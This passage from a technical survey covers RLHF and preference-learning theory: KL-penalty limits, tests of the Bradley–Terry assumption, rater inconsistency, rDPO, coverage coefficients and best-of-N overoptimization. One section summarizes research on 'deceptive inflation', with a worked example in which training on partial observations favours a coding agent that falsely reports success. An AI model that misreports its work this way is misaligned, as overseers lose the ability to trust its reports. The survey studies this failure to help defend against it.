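Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate how much any method can raise a given reward for a given KL divergence from the original model. For the best policy under the KL penalty, the gain in average reward is exactly

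$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

In the earlier example with $\beta=0.5$, training raised Ramaphosa's probability from 0.40 to 0.83. The two divergences are 0.39 and 0.47, and half their sum is 0.43, which equals the gain. The formula needs no assumption about the distribution of rewards. The paper also rewrites the formula so that a developer can estimate the limit from the original model's responses before training.

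On a safety task and a summarization task, the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO fell well short of this limit, as did DPO. Best-of-N generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Earlier theorists had correctly proved that it cannot reach the limit for any finite N, but it came close on both tasks.

The limit concerns whichever reward the developer supplies, so if that reward is learned and flawed, a method nearer the limit may produce worse answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that the loss from using a flawed reward grows exponentially with its error and with $1/\beta$. The loss cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards, so the exponential growth can hold only for some values of the error and $1/\beta$, or as an upper bound. They also prove that averaging many reward models removes the problem if the models' errors are unbiased.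 Models that share the same mistakes don't meet this condition, so averaging them doesn't remove the problem.

### Proofs that models cannot do something

Impossibility claims need the same scrutiny. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* discusses *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. The paper became widely known as a proof that language models will always make things up.

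The paper defines hallucination as any failure to reproduce exactly the output of a computable function, meaning one that some computer program can calculate. The proof, which uses diagonalization, numbers all the possible models and defines a function whose correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, to question 2 from model 2's, and so on. The function is computable, but every model gets at least one question wrong.

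The proof that hallucination is inevitable counts any output that differs from a computable function's output as a hallucination. Under this definition, a pocket calculator hallucinates, because there are computable functions it cannot calculate, and so does a model that honestly answers "I don't know". The proof gives no error rate for the questions people ask, so a model that erred once in a billion answers would be consistent with it. Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that hallucinations can be inevitable in this sense and still statistically negligible.

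The models in the theorem also differ from many deployed systems because they learn only from examples of inputs and outputs. Xu and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't apply to models with other information about the correct answer, and Web Directions includes systems that search documents or run code in this group. Such systems can still invent facts, but finding out how often requires measurement.

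## Evidence from human raters on the Bradley–Terry assumption

Most of the theorems above assume the Bradley–Terry model, which is still standard for reward learning in the October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues. In this model, log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so for any three responses, two of the win rates determine the third. If A beats B in 70% of votes and B beats C in 70%, each with odds of 7 to 3, then A must beat C in 84.5% of votes, with odds of 49 to 9.

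### Testing the formula on three responses

A developer could test the prediction by showing each of the three pairs to many raters. With 100 votes per pair, the difference between the measured share for A over C and the share predicted from the other two pairs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a measured share of 70% would be strong evidence against the formula.

The exact shape of the formula is much harder to check. If raters' random errors follow the normal distribution instead of the Gumbel distribution, the formula becomes the older Thurstone model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which predicts 85.3% instead of 84.5%. Distinguishing the two models would take about 18,000 votes per pair, and the difference hardly matters for most purposes.

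Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry formula without forming a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) states that, for scores to explain the preferences, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 70% of the vote, the ranking is clear, but the sum is 0.85. The paper splits such log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, provide formal tests for the cyclic part. They write that practitioners rarely verify the assumption although violations are common, and their tests find substantial violations in real data.

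Counting cycles can mislead, because some appear even when raters follow the formula exactly. If one rater votes on each pair in the 70–70–84.5 example, the three votes form a cycle 15% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures language models' preferences among films, therefore compares its cycle count with two baselines, one from coin flips and one from fitted Bradley–Terry scores. The formula also makes a cycle and its reverse equally likely, so if one occurs more often than the other over many rounds of votes on the same triple, that is evidence against the formula.

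### Why most preference data cannot test it

Such tests need several votes on each pair in a triple. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical training set compares each response only once, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between the answers of two language models, which had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. Researchers can use those votes to test whether models have stable scores, but not whether individual responses do.

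A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but at most about 53,000 of these come from direct comparisons. The rest come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset counts a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Because these labels are based on each comment's score, they cannot form a cycle, even if readers' preferences do.

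Data cleaning can also hide violations of the Bradley–Terry assumption. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive and uses the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation. Its pipeline keeps a label if a trusted reward model and a further judge agree with it, and corrects or down-weights labels that would create cycles. On objective questions, this raised agreement with human judgment from 81% for human annotation alone to 93%. The cleaned labels may well be better training data, but they fit a single score partly because the pipeline removed labels that didn't fit.

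The assumption is thus only partly testable, but a large developer could collect enough votes for the test. Checking 200 triples, with 100 votes on each of the three pairs in a triple, would take 60,000 votes, about the number of prompts in UltraFeedback.

### How steady individual raters are

Some datasets do contain repeated judgments by the same person, although these are scores, not votes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two of them, PRISM and PluriHarms. People scored chat responses in PRISM, and 100 people scored how harmful prompts were in PluriHarms, both on scales up to 100. They looked for similar items that the same person had scored and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

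In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but the median rater's rate was 56%. Both figures can be right if raters with many similar pairs were unusually consistent. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first rater had no real preference to report, while the second had reasons for either score and may have weighed them differently each time.

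For PluriHarms, the best evidence comes from three pairs of prompts that mean the same thing but are worded differently. In 71% of cases the rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language.

The Bradley–Terry model allows for some inconsistency because it assumes that raters make random errors, which average out with more votes. A more serious problem is that the errors seem to lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. If errors lean towards permissive judgments, more votes won't remove the bias, and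 a reward model will learn it as part of the score.

The scale may explain part of this pattern. A rater who gives nearly every harmful prompt a score close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent by 15 points than one who uses the middle of the scale. Strict raters would then look more consistent even if they were no more careful. We also can't tell from the 18.6% figure which judgments were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters produces a better reward model. They did test whether simple screening could identify inconsistent raters in advance, but demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

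### Cycles among people and AI judges

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposed using triples to check a single annotator's consistency. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has contradicted themselves, provided they applied the same criteria each time. Nobody seems to have published how often people comparing chat responses produce such cycles, even though papers on intransitive preferences often cite human cycles as their motivation.

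AI judges are easier to test. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) used Llama 3 models to judge responses from UltraFeedback and another public dataset, and found that the eight-billion-parameter model violated transitivity 10.8% of the time. A violation means the judge prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C. A judge flipping coins would fail at least half the time, so this judge is far more consistent than chance. But developers often use AI judges in place of human raters, and the violations then enter the training data.

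Random error might explain such cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this for seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a self-driving car might sacrifice. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared every pair repeatedly, with four wordings and in both orders. The test required that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of the two margins. This condition is weaker than the Bradley–Terry formula. In the 70–70 example, A has to beat C only 70% of the time. Any model with one score per item and independent errors of the same kind implies the condition.

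The models violated even this condition, and the violations remained significant for every model and task after controls for wording and order. For example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. These violations rule out a family of score-based formulas for these models' choices, though the tests used short items, not chat responses.

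### Consistent raters in an inconsistent group

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose that three raters compare a short answer A, a detailed answer B and a cautious answer C:

| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Maya | A, B, C |
| Jon | B, C, A |
| Li | C, A, B |

Answer A beats answer B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, so it predicts an even split on each pair. KL-penalized training on these scores would leave the reference policy unchanged, which is reasonable when the group has no favourite.

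Suppose that Maya and Jon both rank the answers A, B, C, while Li ranks them C, B, A. There is no cycle, and A is the clear favourite, but each pair splits 67–33. If A beats B and B beats C by that margin, the formula requires A to beat C 80% of the time, so ordinary disagreement between raters is enough to break it. The formula also relies on independent errors, but a rater who likes short answers deviates from the true reward in the same direction on every short answer.

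A misspecified reward model can also favour the wrong response. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues for preferences that depend on something the learner cannot see, such as who the rater is. If the pairs are a uniform random sample, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate (the Borda count) rather than their average value to people. Suppose 60% of users value a terse medical answer at 1 and a fuller one at 0.9. The other 40% cannot follow the terse answer, so they value it at 0 and the fuller one at 1. The terse answer gets the higher score because it wins 60% of the votes, even though its average value is 0.6, compared with 0.94 for the fuller answer.

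One remedy is to learn the types of rater and model each separately, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise votes alone cannot identify the types, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Very different groups can produce the same votes. Suppose half the raters in a polarized group rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a mixed group, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both groups. Full rankings would distinguish them, because nobody in the polarized group puts B first and a third of the mixed group does. In this example, knowing which votes came from the same person would also be enough, since everyone in the polarized group who prefers A to B also prefers B to C.

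Chawla and colleagues nevertheless estimate types from pairwise data by assuming that each type follows a Bradley–Terry model with added random choices. The method recovered up to four types well from data simulated under that assumption, and did worse with five. Applied to people's choices in the self-driving car dilemmas, it found the equivalent of about 2.6 orderings. Language models ranged from one ordering for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The human figure suggests that a single score summarizes people's moral judgments in these dilemmas poorly, but that figure is only as reliable as the assumption about each type.

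### Raters who see only part of what the model did

Votes can follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly and still teach the wrong reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues proved this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a paper on raters who see only part of a model's behaviour. In their theory, a rater who sees an observation $o$ considers what might really have happened and judges by the average:

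$$G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid o)\,G(s),$$

where $G(s)$ is the true value of a course of events $s$, and $B(s\mid o)$ is the probability that the rater gives it after seeing $o$. The rater then votes by the Bradley–Terry formula, using $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the score. With unlimited votes, RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly, and the model learns to produce whatever looks best to the rater.

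Suppose a coding agent fixes 80% of bugs and the rater reads only its final message. A fixed bug is worth 1, an admitted failure 0, and a hidden failure −1. The rater gives a success message a 95% chance of being true, so $G_{\text{obs}}$ for that message is $0.95-0.05=0.9$. An agent that admits its failures gets an average of $0.8\times0.9=0.72$ from the rater, while one that always reports success gets 0.9. Training on these ratings therefore favours the dishonest agent, even though its true average value is 0.6 and the honest agent's is 0.8.

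Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the model makes its work look better than it is, though it doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. They prove that when the policy that looks best is worse than the truly best one, it must make raters overestimate its work more, underestimate it less, or both. Reducing underestimation can also be harmful if the model gives up useful work to show raters what it has done.

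No one can tell from the votes alone whether the learned score reflects what happened or only what raters saw. More votes on triples would not reveal the problem, because the votes fit a score. Someone has to check what the agent did. The paper explores a remedy that models raters' beliefs, but this requires knowing what those beliefs are.

### Provably Robust DPO and random label flips

Theorists who want to allow for rater error usually assume that it is random. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suppose that raters' true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that something then reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate. The rate must be below one half and the same for every comparison, and the learner must know it. Let $\ell(y_w,y_l)$ be the DPO loss on one comparison and $\ell(y_l,y_w)$ the loss with the label reversed.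 The method, rDPO, replaces the DPO loss with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. If a response's recorded vote share is $p$ and the flip rate is $\varepsilon$, rDPO trains towards $(p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For example, if the true share is 70% and the flip rate is 10%, the recorded share is 66%, and the formula recovers the 70%.

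For policies that are log-linear in fixed features, with a reference policy that covers every feature direction, the bound on the gap grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. Keeping the same bound therefore takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 10%, and 25 times as many at 40%. For neural networks, the paper's bound on the error in the weights has a term that doesn't vanish with more data.

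The result of rDPO depends heavily on the flip rate the developer assumes. In the example above, if the developer assumes 20%, rDPO trains towards a share of 77%. At 40%, the formula gives an impossible 130%, and the loss on that pair has no minimum. The developer cannot work out the rate from the votes on one pair, since a recorded 66% may be a true 66% with no flips. Obvious comparisons can partly test an assumed rate, because they give an upper limit. If raters choose the clearly better answer 97% of the time, a flip rate that is the same everywhere cannot exceed 3%.

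In the first experiment, a GPT-2 model completed film reviews from IMDb, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, scoring positive reviews near 1. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues built 12,000 comparisons, used 10,000 for training and set the flip rate themselves, reversing each label with 40% probability. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and a variant that smooths the labels reached 0.83. rDPO's correction works when the flips are random and their rate is known. But the clean labels always favoured the review with the higher reward, so even this test did not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

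The second experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, where the error rate is unknown. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried flip rates from 10% to 40% and kept 10%, which best predicted held-out labels. Those labels come from the same raters and have the same kinds of errors, so this tuning does not measure the actual flip rate. For a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO. For GPT-2, the figures were 24% and 22%. The table has no margins of error, so the differences could be due to chance, especially the smaller one.

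Random flips pull every vote share towards 50% but never change which response has the majority, whereas a systematic bias can. Suppose 55% of careful judgments would favour the safer of two answers, but a permissive lean of the kind Ghafouri and colleagues report lowers the recorded share to 45%. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, rDPO adjusts this to 44%, further from the 55% of careful judgments. The correction always moves shares away from 50%, so it strengthens wrong majorities as well as right ones. The theorem assumes that errors are unrelated to content, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that some of raters' errors are related to it.

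### Settling for the correct order

Sun and colleagues respond to doubts about the Bradley–Terry formula by arguing that a reward model may not need it. To pick the best of several responses, the model only has to rank them correctly. They instead make the weaker assumption that raters are more likely to choose the better response when the difference in true reward is larger. This allows the normal distribution, the Gumbel and many others. It also justifies the simpler method of training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response will win.

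The weaker assumption still requires that each response have a true reward and that most raters prefer the response with the higher reward. It therefore excludes both the cycle of Maya, Jon and Li and the medical example, where the majority chose the answer with the lower average value.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the differences between them. In the earlier example, with a reference probability of 0.4 for Ramaphosa and $\beta=1$, a reward difference of 1 raises the probability to 64% and a difference of 3 raises it to 93%, although the order is the same.

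Even with the best choice of its constants, the accompanying theorem guarantees a better ranking than coin flips only if the reward model agrees with more than 98% of the raters' labels. In Sun and colleagues' own example, raters label between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly, depending on their ability and on how much the responses differ. The general argument for caring about order doesn't depend on this theorem, but the theorem gives it little support on realistic data.

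### Dropping the hidden score

General preference models replace each response's single score with a list of numbers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes the log-odds of a preference from the two responses' lists. In the simplest version, each response is an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface, and the log-odds equal the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other. Three arrows 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time. With longer lists, the model can represent any pattern of preferences among a given number of responses. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

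Zhang and colleagues tested the general model on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The general model predicted 100% of the preferences in these cycles, and Bradley–Terry reward models predicted between 50% and 63%. This shows that the general model can learn a cycle, but it isn't evidence that raters have cyclic preferences. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the best general model scored 82.3% with a small Gemma model as its base, against 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With a larger Llama model as the base, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%.

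The benefit for trained chat models is less clear. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference model in 12 settings on AlpacaEval 2.0. The general model led to higher raw win rates and longer answers in all 12. After the benchmark's correction for length, the general model's win rate was lower in 10.

Giving up scores also creates theoretical problems. With a score, the best response is the one that scores highest. Without one, training has to aim for the equilibrium of a game, and data that cover a good policy may not be enough to find it, as the earlier impossibility result for general preferences showed. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem. When the general model represents responses as arrows on a flat surface, it cannot represent one response beating every member of a cycle, because an arrow only beats those within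 the half-turn on one side of it, and three arrows in a cycle never fit inside a half-turn. Using longer lists of numbers to represent responses helps, but for any fixed length, some cycle still causes the problem. A model that can represent disagreements about style might therefore fail to represent that everyone prefers a safe answer to all of the unsafe ones.

Their solution adds an ordinary score back in, so that the log-odds are a difference in scores plus a cyclic part. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, this hybrid improved on both simpler models, with a gain of 1.23% for a small Gemma model. A real but small cyclic part could explain a gain of that size, but so could the model's extra flexibility. Collecting repeated human votes on the same triples of responses would help distinguish these explanations.

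## Measuring coverage in language models

Even if raters' votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, a reward model learns only from the responses in its data. Most guarantees therefore also assume coverage, meaning that the data represent the responses a policy would produce. This assumption is hard to satisfy for text because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, so small differences multiply. Suppose a trained policy gives each token of a 500-token response 1.05 times its reference probability, for instance 21% instead of 20%. The ratio for the whole response is then $1.05^{500}$, or about $4\times10^{10}$.

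If ratios of this size are typical of the policy, its average ratio $C^\pi$ is at least this large. Keeping the limit $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon}$ below 0.1 would then require the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data to be below one two-millionth of a point.

### Versions of the coefficient

The table compares the main versions using the earlier example, in which a policy gives 10% probability to an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts. Suppose this is the rarest possible answer and the other answers keep their old proportions.

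| Version | What it measures | Value in the example | Guarantee that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | Largest ratio that any policy could have for any response | 1,000,000 | DPO, as analysed by Song and colleagues |
| Coverage in a KL ball | Largest ratio among policies no further from the reference, in KL, than the new one | 100,000 | Online RLHF, in the same analysis |
| Worst-case ratio for one policy | Largest ratio for the comparison policy | 100,000 | The better of two bounds for best-of-N |
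| Average ratio for one policy | Mean ratio over the comparison policy's responses | 10,000 | χPO |
| Relative reward error | Error on the comparison policy's responses, divided by error on the data | Depends on the reward class | RPO |
| Feature coverage | How well the data cover the directions in which features vary | Depends on the features | Methods with linear rewards, such as that of Zhu and colleagues |

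Feature coverage can hold when every version based on probabilities fails. For a feature list $\phi$, the coefficient is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\phi(y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(y)\big],\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E_{y\sim\text{data}}\big[\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top\big].$$

A reward might add one number if an answer cites a source and another if it admits doubt. If half the answers in the data do only the first and half do only the second, an answer that does both never appears in the data, so its probability ratio is infinite. But its feature coefficient is 4, so the reward model's error on it is at most twice the root-mean-square error on the data. Song and colleagues use this kind of coverage to explain how DPO can improve a model while lowering the probability of both responses in a pair. With linear features, DPO can correctly raise the probability of the best response even when the data don't contain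 it. The argument requires the reward to be linear in those features.

For text, the worst case inside the KL ball is nearly as bad as global coverage. With learned rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the analysis limits the trained policy's KL divergence to 40. As calculated earlier, some 100-token answers have a reference probability of $10^{-450}$ or less. A policy could give one with probability $10^{-450}$ in 3% of its responses, about $3\times10^{448}$ times as often as the reference policy, and stay inside the ball. For the exact KL-penalized policy, the exponential formula limits this ratio to $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$, but a bound with that factor is still useless in practice.

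### Why DPO needs broader coverage than online RLHF

Online RLHF samples new responses from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to them. DPO restrains the policy only on responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues prove that this difference matters, using a problem with three possible responses, only two of which the reference policy produces.

DPO's implied reward in this problem may be too low by just 0.01 for both of the familiar responses. With $\beta=0.1$, each then gets $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of its ideal probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which the reference policy never gives. Online RLHF would sample that response and incur an infinite penalty, so its solution avoids the response. This holds only if the learned reward is bounded. Otherwise, online RLHF fails on the same problem.

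The theorem shows that accuracy on the data does not control what DPO does elsewhere. DPO's objective falls to minus infinity in the theorem, but developers shouldn't expect this in practice. The infinite value comes from the KL penalty in the objective, and a real language model rarely gives a response a probability of exactly zero. The policy's true reward falls by at most 9.5% of the possible range.

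Song and colleagues then tested a remedy called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses to the DPO loss. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the baseline summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO's, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 0.4 points over three seeds. The KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. HyPO won less often than online RLHF with PPO, and they acknowledge that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online training.

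### What a developer can measure

A developer who has both models can compute the ratio for any given response by adding up the differences in token log-probabilities. The average of these sums over sampled responses is the KL divergence. It also gives a lower limit on the average ratio, since the mean of a set of numbers is never below the exponential of their mean logarithm:

$$C^\pi\ \ge\ e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

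$C^\pi$ is therefore at least about $10^{30}$ for the DPO model with a KL of 69, even though the summaries were at most 53 tokens long. It is at least $2\times10^{21}$ for HyPO. Any policy class that contains these trained models lacks useful global coverage.

The average ratio is much harder to estimate than this lower limit. If the log-ratios of the earlier policy with a ratio of $4\times10^{10}$ follow a bell curve, its true average ratio is about $10^{21}$. Nearly all of that average comes from responses that the policy gives about once in a trillion attempts, so an average over 1,000 samples would typically be near $10^{17}$.

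Effective sample size is another common substitute. It tells a developer how many responses from the new policy would be worth as much as $n$ responses from the reference policy, after weighting each by its ratio $w_i$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{C^\pi}.$$

For the policy that moved Ramaphosa's probability from 0.40 to 0.83, 10,000 reference responses are worth about 5,600. The approximation is unreliable when coverage is poor. The formula never gives less than 1, so with 60,000 responses the implied coefficient can't exceed 60,000. It can also indicate perfect coverage when coverage is bad. In the table's example, 10,000 reference responses would miss the one-in-a-million answer 99% of the time. All the weights would then be equal, and the implied coefficient would be 1 instead of 10,000.

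If several models or unknown sources wrote the responses, as in PRISM, the developer doesn't have the probabilities and must estimate the ratios, for example by training a classifier to tell the two sets of responses apart. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends using such density-ratio estimates, or scores based on feature coverage, to decide whether to deploy in reinforcement learning generally. For text, the errors compound with length, so an estimate that is 1% too high for every token is 145 times the true value after 500 tokens.

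No sampling scheme can find the largest ratio over all possible responses, or the ratio for a best policy that nobody has. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that in pretraining, coverage of human-written text cannot in general be estimated, because nobody knows how likely people are to write a given text. Distillation is an exception, because a known model generated the data.

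### Success within k samples

If a model writes $k$ responses to a prompt and a perfect judge picks the best, the resulting comparison policy has good coverage by construction. A response can be picked only if it is among the $k$, so this procedure raises its probability by at most a factor of $k$, and both single-policy ratios are therefore at most $k$. The quality of this policy remains unknown, but on tasks with an automatic checker a developer can measure it as pass@k, the share of prompts on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

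*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@16 in this role. After ordinary fine-tuning, its seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model solved 53.0% of the programming tasks in MBPP+ at the first attempt and 74.7% within 16 attempts. So there is a policy with a coverage coefficient of at most 16 that solves about 75%. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 would give $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon}=0.2$. Even leaving out constants, that error of 20 percentage points would cancel nearly all of the 22-point gain.

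Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of coverage. With 256 attempts, a developer has only a 2.5% chance of seeing an answer with a probability of one in 10,000. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing achieves a pass@16 of 99%. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish coverage of correct final answers from coverage of whole responses, which is more demanding because it includes the reasoning.

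Measured coverage also depends on the test conditions. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, pass@256 fell from 0.512 to 0.483 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and rose from 0.633 to 0.642 for a 4-billion-parameter model. But 21.6% of the larger model's responses ran past the length limit before training, compared with 1.2% after, so unfinished answers partly explain its lower score before training. Adding instructions to the prompt raised the untrained smaller model's score from 0.512 to 0.544.

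In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), training on a random reward raised pass@64 from 56% to 87% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The reward contained no information about the tasks, so a low pass@k doesn't necessarily mean the original model lacked the relevant knowledge.

### Why best-of-N gets worse with more samples

Real systems have to replace the perfect judge with a learned reward model. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and one response in 1,000 is a peculiar wrong answer that the reward model scores above everything else, the highest-scoring of 10 responses is correct about 96% of the time. With 1,000 responses the figure drops to 37%, because the peculiar answer is usually among them and gets the highest score. With 8,192 it is close to zero.

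Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound that describes both effects. For a single prompt, let $e$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference responses. Once $N$ is large enough for the comparison policy's coverage,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi_N)\ \lesssim\ \frac{R_{\max}\,C^{\pi^\star}\log(R_{\max}/e)}{N}+e\sqrt N.$$

The first term is the risk that none of the $N$ responses is as good as the comparison policy's, and it falls as $N$ grows. The second is the loss from relying on an imperfect reward model. It follows from the earlier argument, because best-of-N raises no response's probability by more than a factor of $N$, so its coverage coefficient is at most $N$ and its average reward error is at most $e\sqrt N$.

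With $R_{\max}=1$, $C^{\pi^\star}=16$, $e=0.01$ and constants omitted, the two terms balance at about 380 samples, where the bound is 0.39. At 10,000 samples, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous. If the worst-case ratio is also 16, a second theorem applies and gives a bound of 0.10 at about 74 samples.

With the best choice of $N$, the first bound shrinks like $e^{2/3}$, so making it ten times smaller requires a reward model about 32 times as accurate. The paper also proves that for every $N$, there is a problem with good average coverage on which best-of-N loses at least about $e^{2/3}$, so a tighter analysis could not improve this rate. If $N$ is small, no method sees enough responses to find the good ones, and if $N$ is large, best-of-N picks rare responses that are overrated. Another lower bound shows that every method using the same reward model must, on some problem, lose at least $\tfrac14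 e\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}}$, which is 0.01 in this example.

Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that applies χPO's penalty while sampling and matches this last limit up to a constant. It first uses a batch of responses to set a threshold, then accepts each response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, no response becomes more than 11 times as likely. The peculiar wrong answer would then appear at most 1.1% of the time, however many responses the developer draws. As with χPO, the ideal $\beta$ depends on unknown quantities, so developers have to tune it.

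For the experiments, the team generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and drew subsets of them. The table shows the percentage change in Mistral-7B's accuracy, with standard errors, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder problems (MATH). The reward models appear in order of size.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best of 8,192 | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best of 8,192 | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
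| OASST | −12.1 ± 2.0 | 4.2 ± 1.8 | −20.1 ± 8.3 | 10.3 ± 6.5 |
| GEMMA-RM | 22.5 ± 2.1 | 25.4 ± 1.9 | 47.5 ± 9.1 | 46.2 ± 8.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 58.3 ± 1.9 | 57.3 ± 1.8 | 133.1 ± 12.2 | 129.6 ± 11.6 |
| ARMO-RM | 63.7 ± 1.8 | 53.2 ± 1.8 | 102.1 ± 10.3 | 91.4 ± 9.4 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 responses gave worse results than taking a single response, as the theory predicts. With ARMO-RM on GSM8K, plain best-of-N beat pessimism by ten points, even though the comparison used the best $\beta$ for pessimism and an untuned $N$. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-N does well here because answers are either right or wrong. If a policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference policy, the ratio of its probability to the reference policy's is the same for each of those answers. Its worst-case and average coverage are therefore equal, and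 the better bound applies. They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage on finer-grained judgments, such as whether a proof is correct throughout.

### How pretraining supplies coverage

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both depend on good responses that the model can already produce. Chen and colleagues ask why pretraining would supply them, and measure coverage by a profile instead of an average:

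$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\mathbb P_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

where $\pi_D$ is the source of the training text and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. This is the share of text that the model underrates by a factor of $N$ or more. It tolerates a few complete failures, which the KL divergence does not. Suppose that one text in 1,000 has an unusual form and the training set of 500 happens to contain none. A model that gives this form zero probability has an infinite KL divergence from the source, but its coverage profile is only 0.001.

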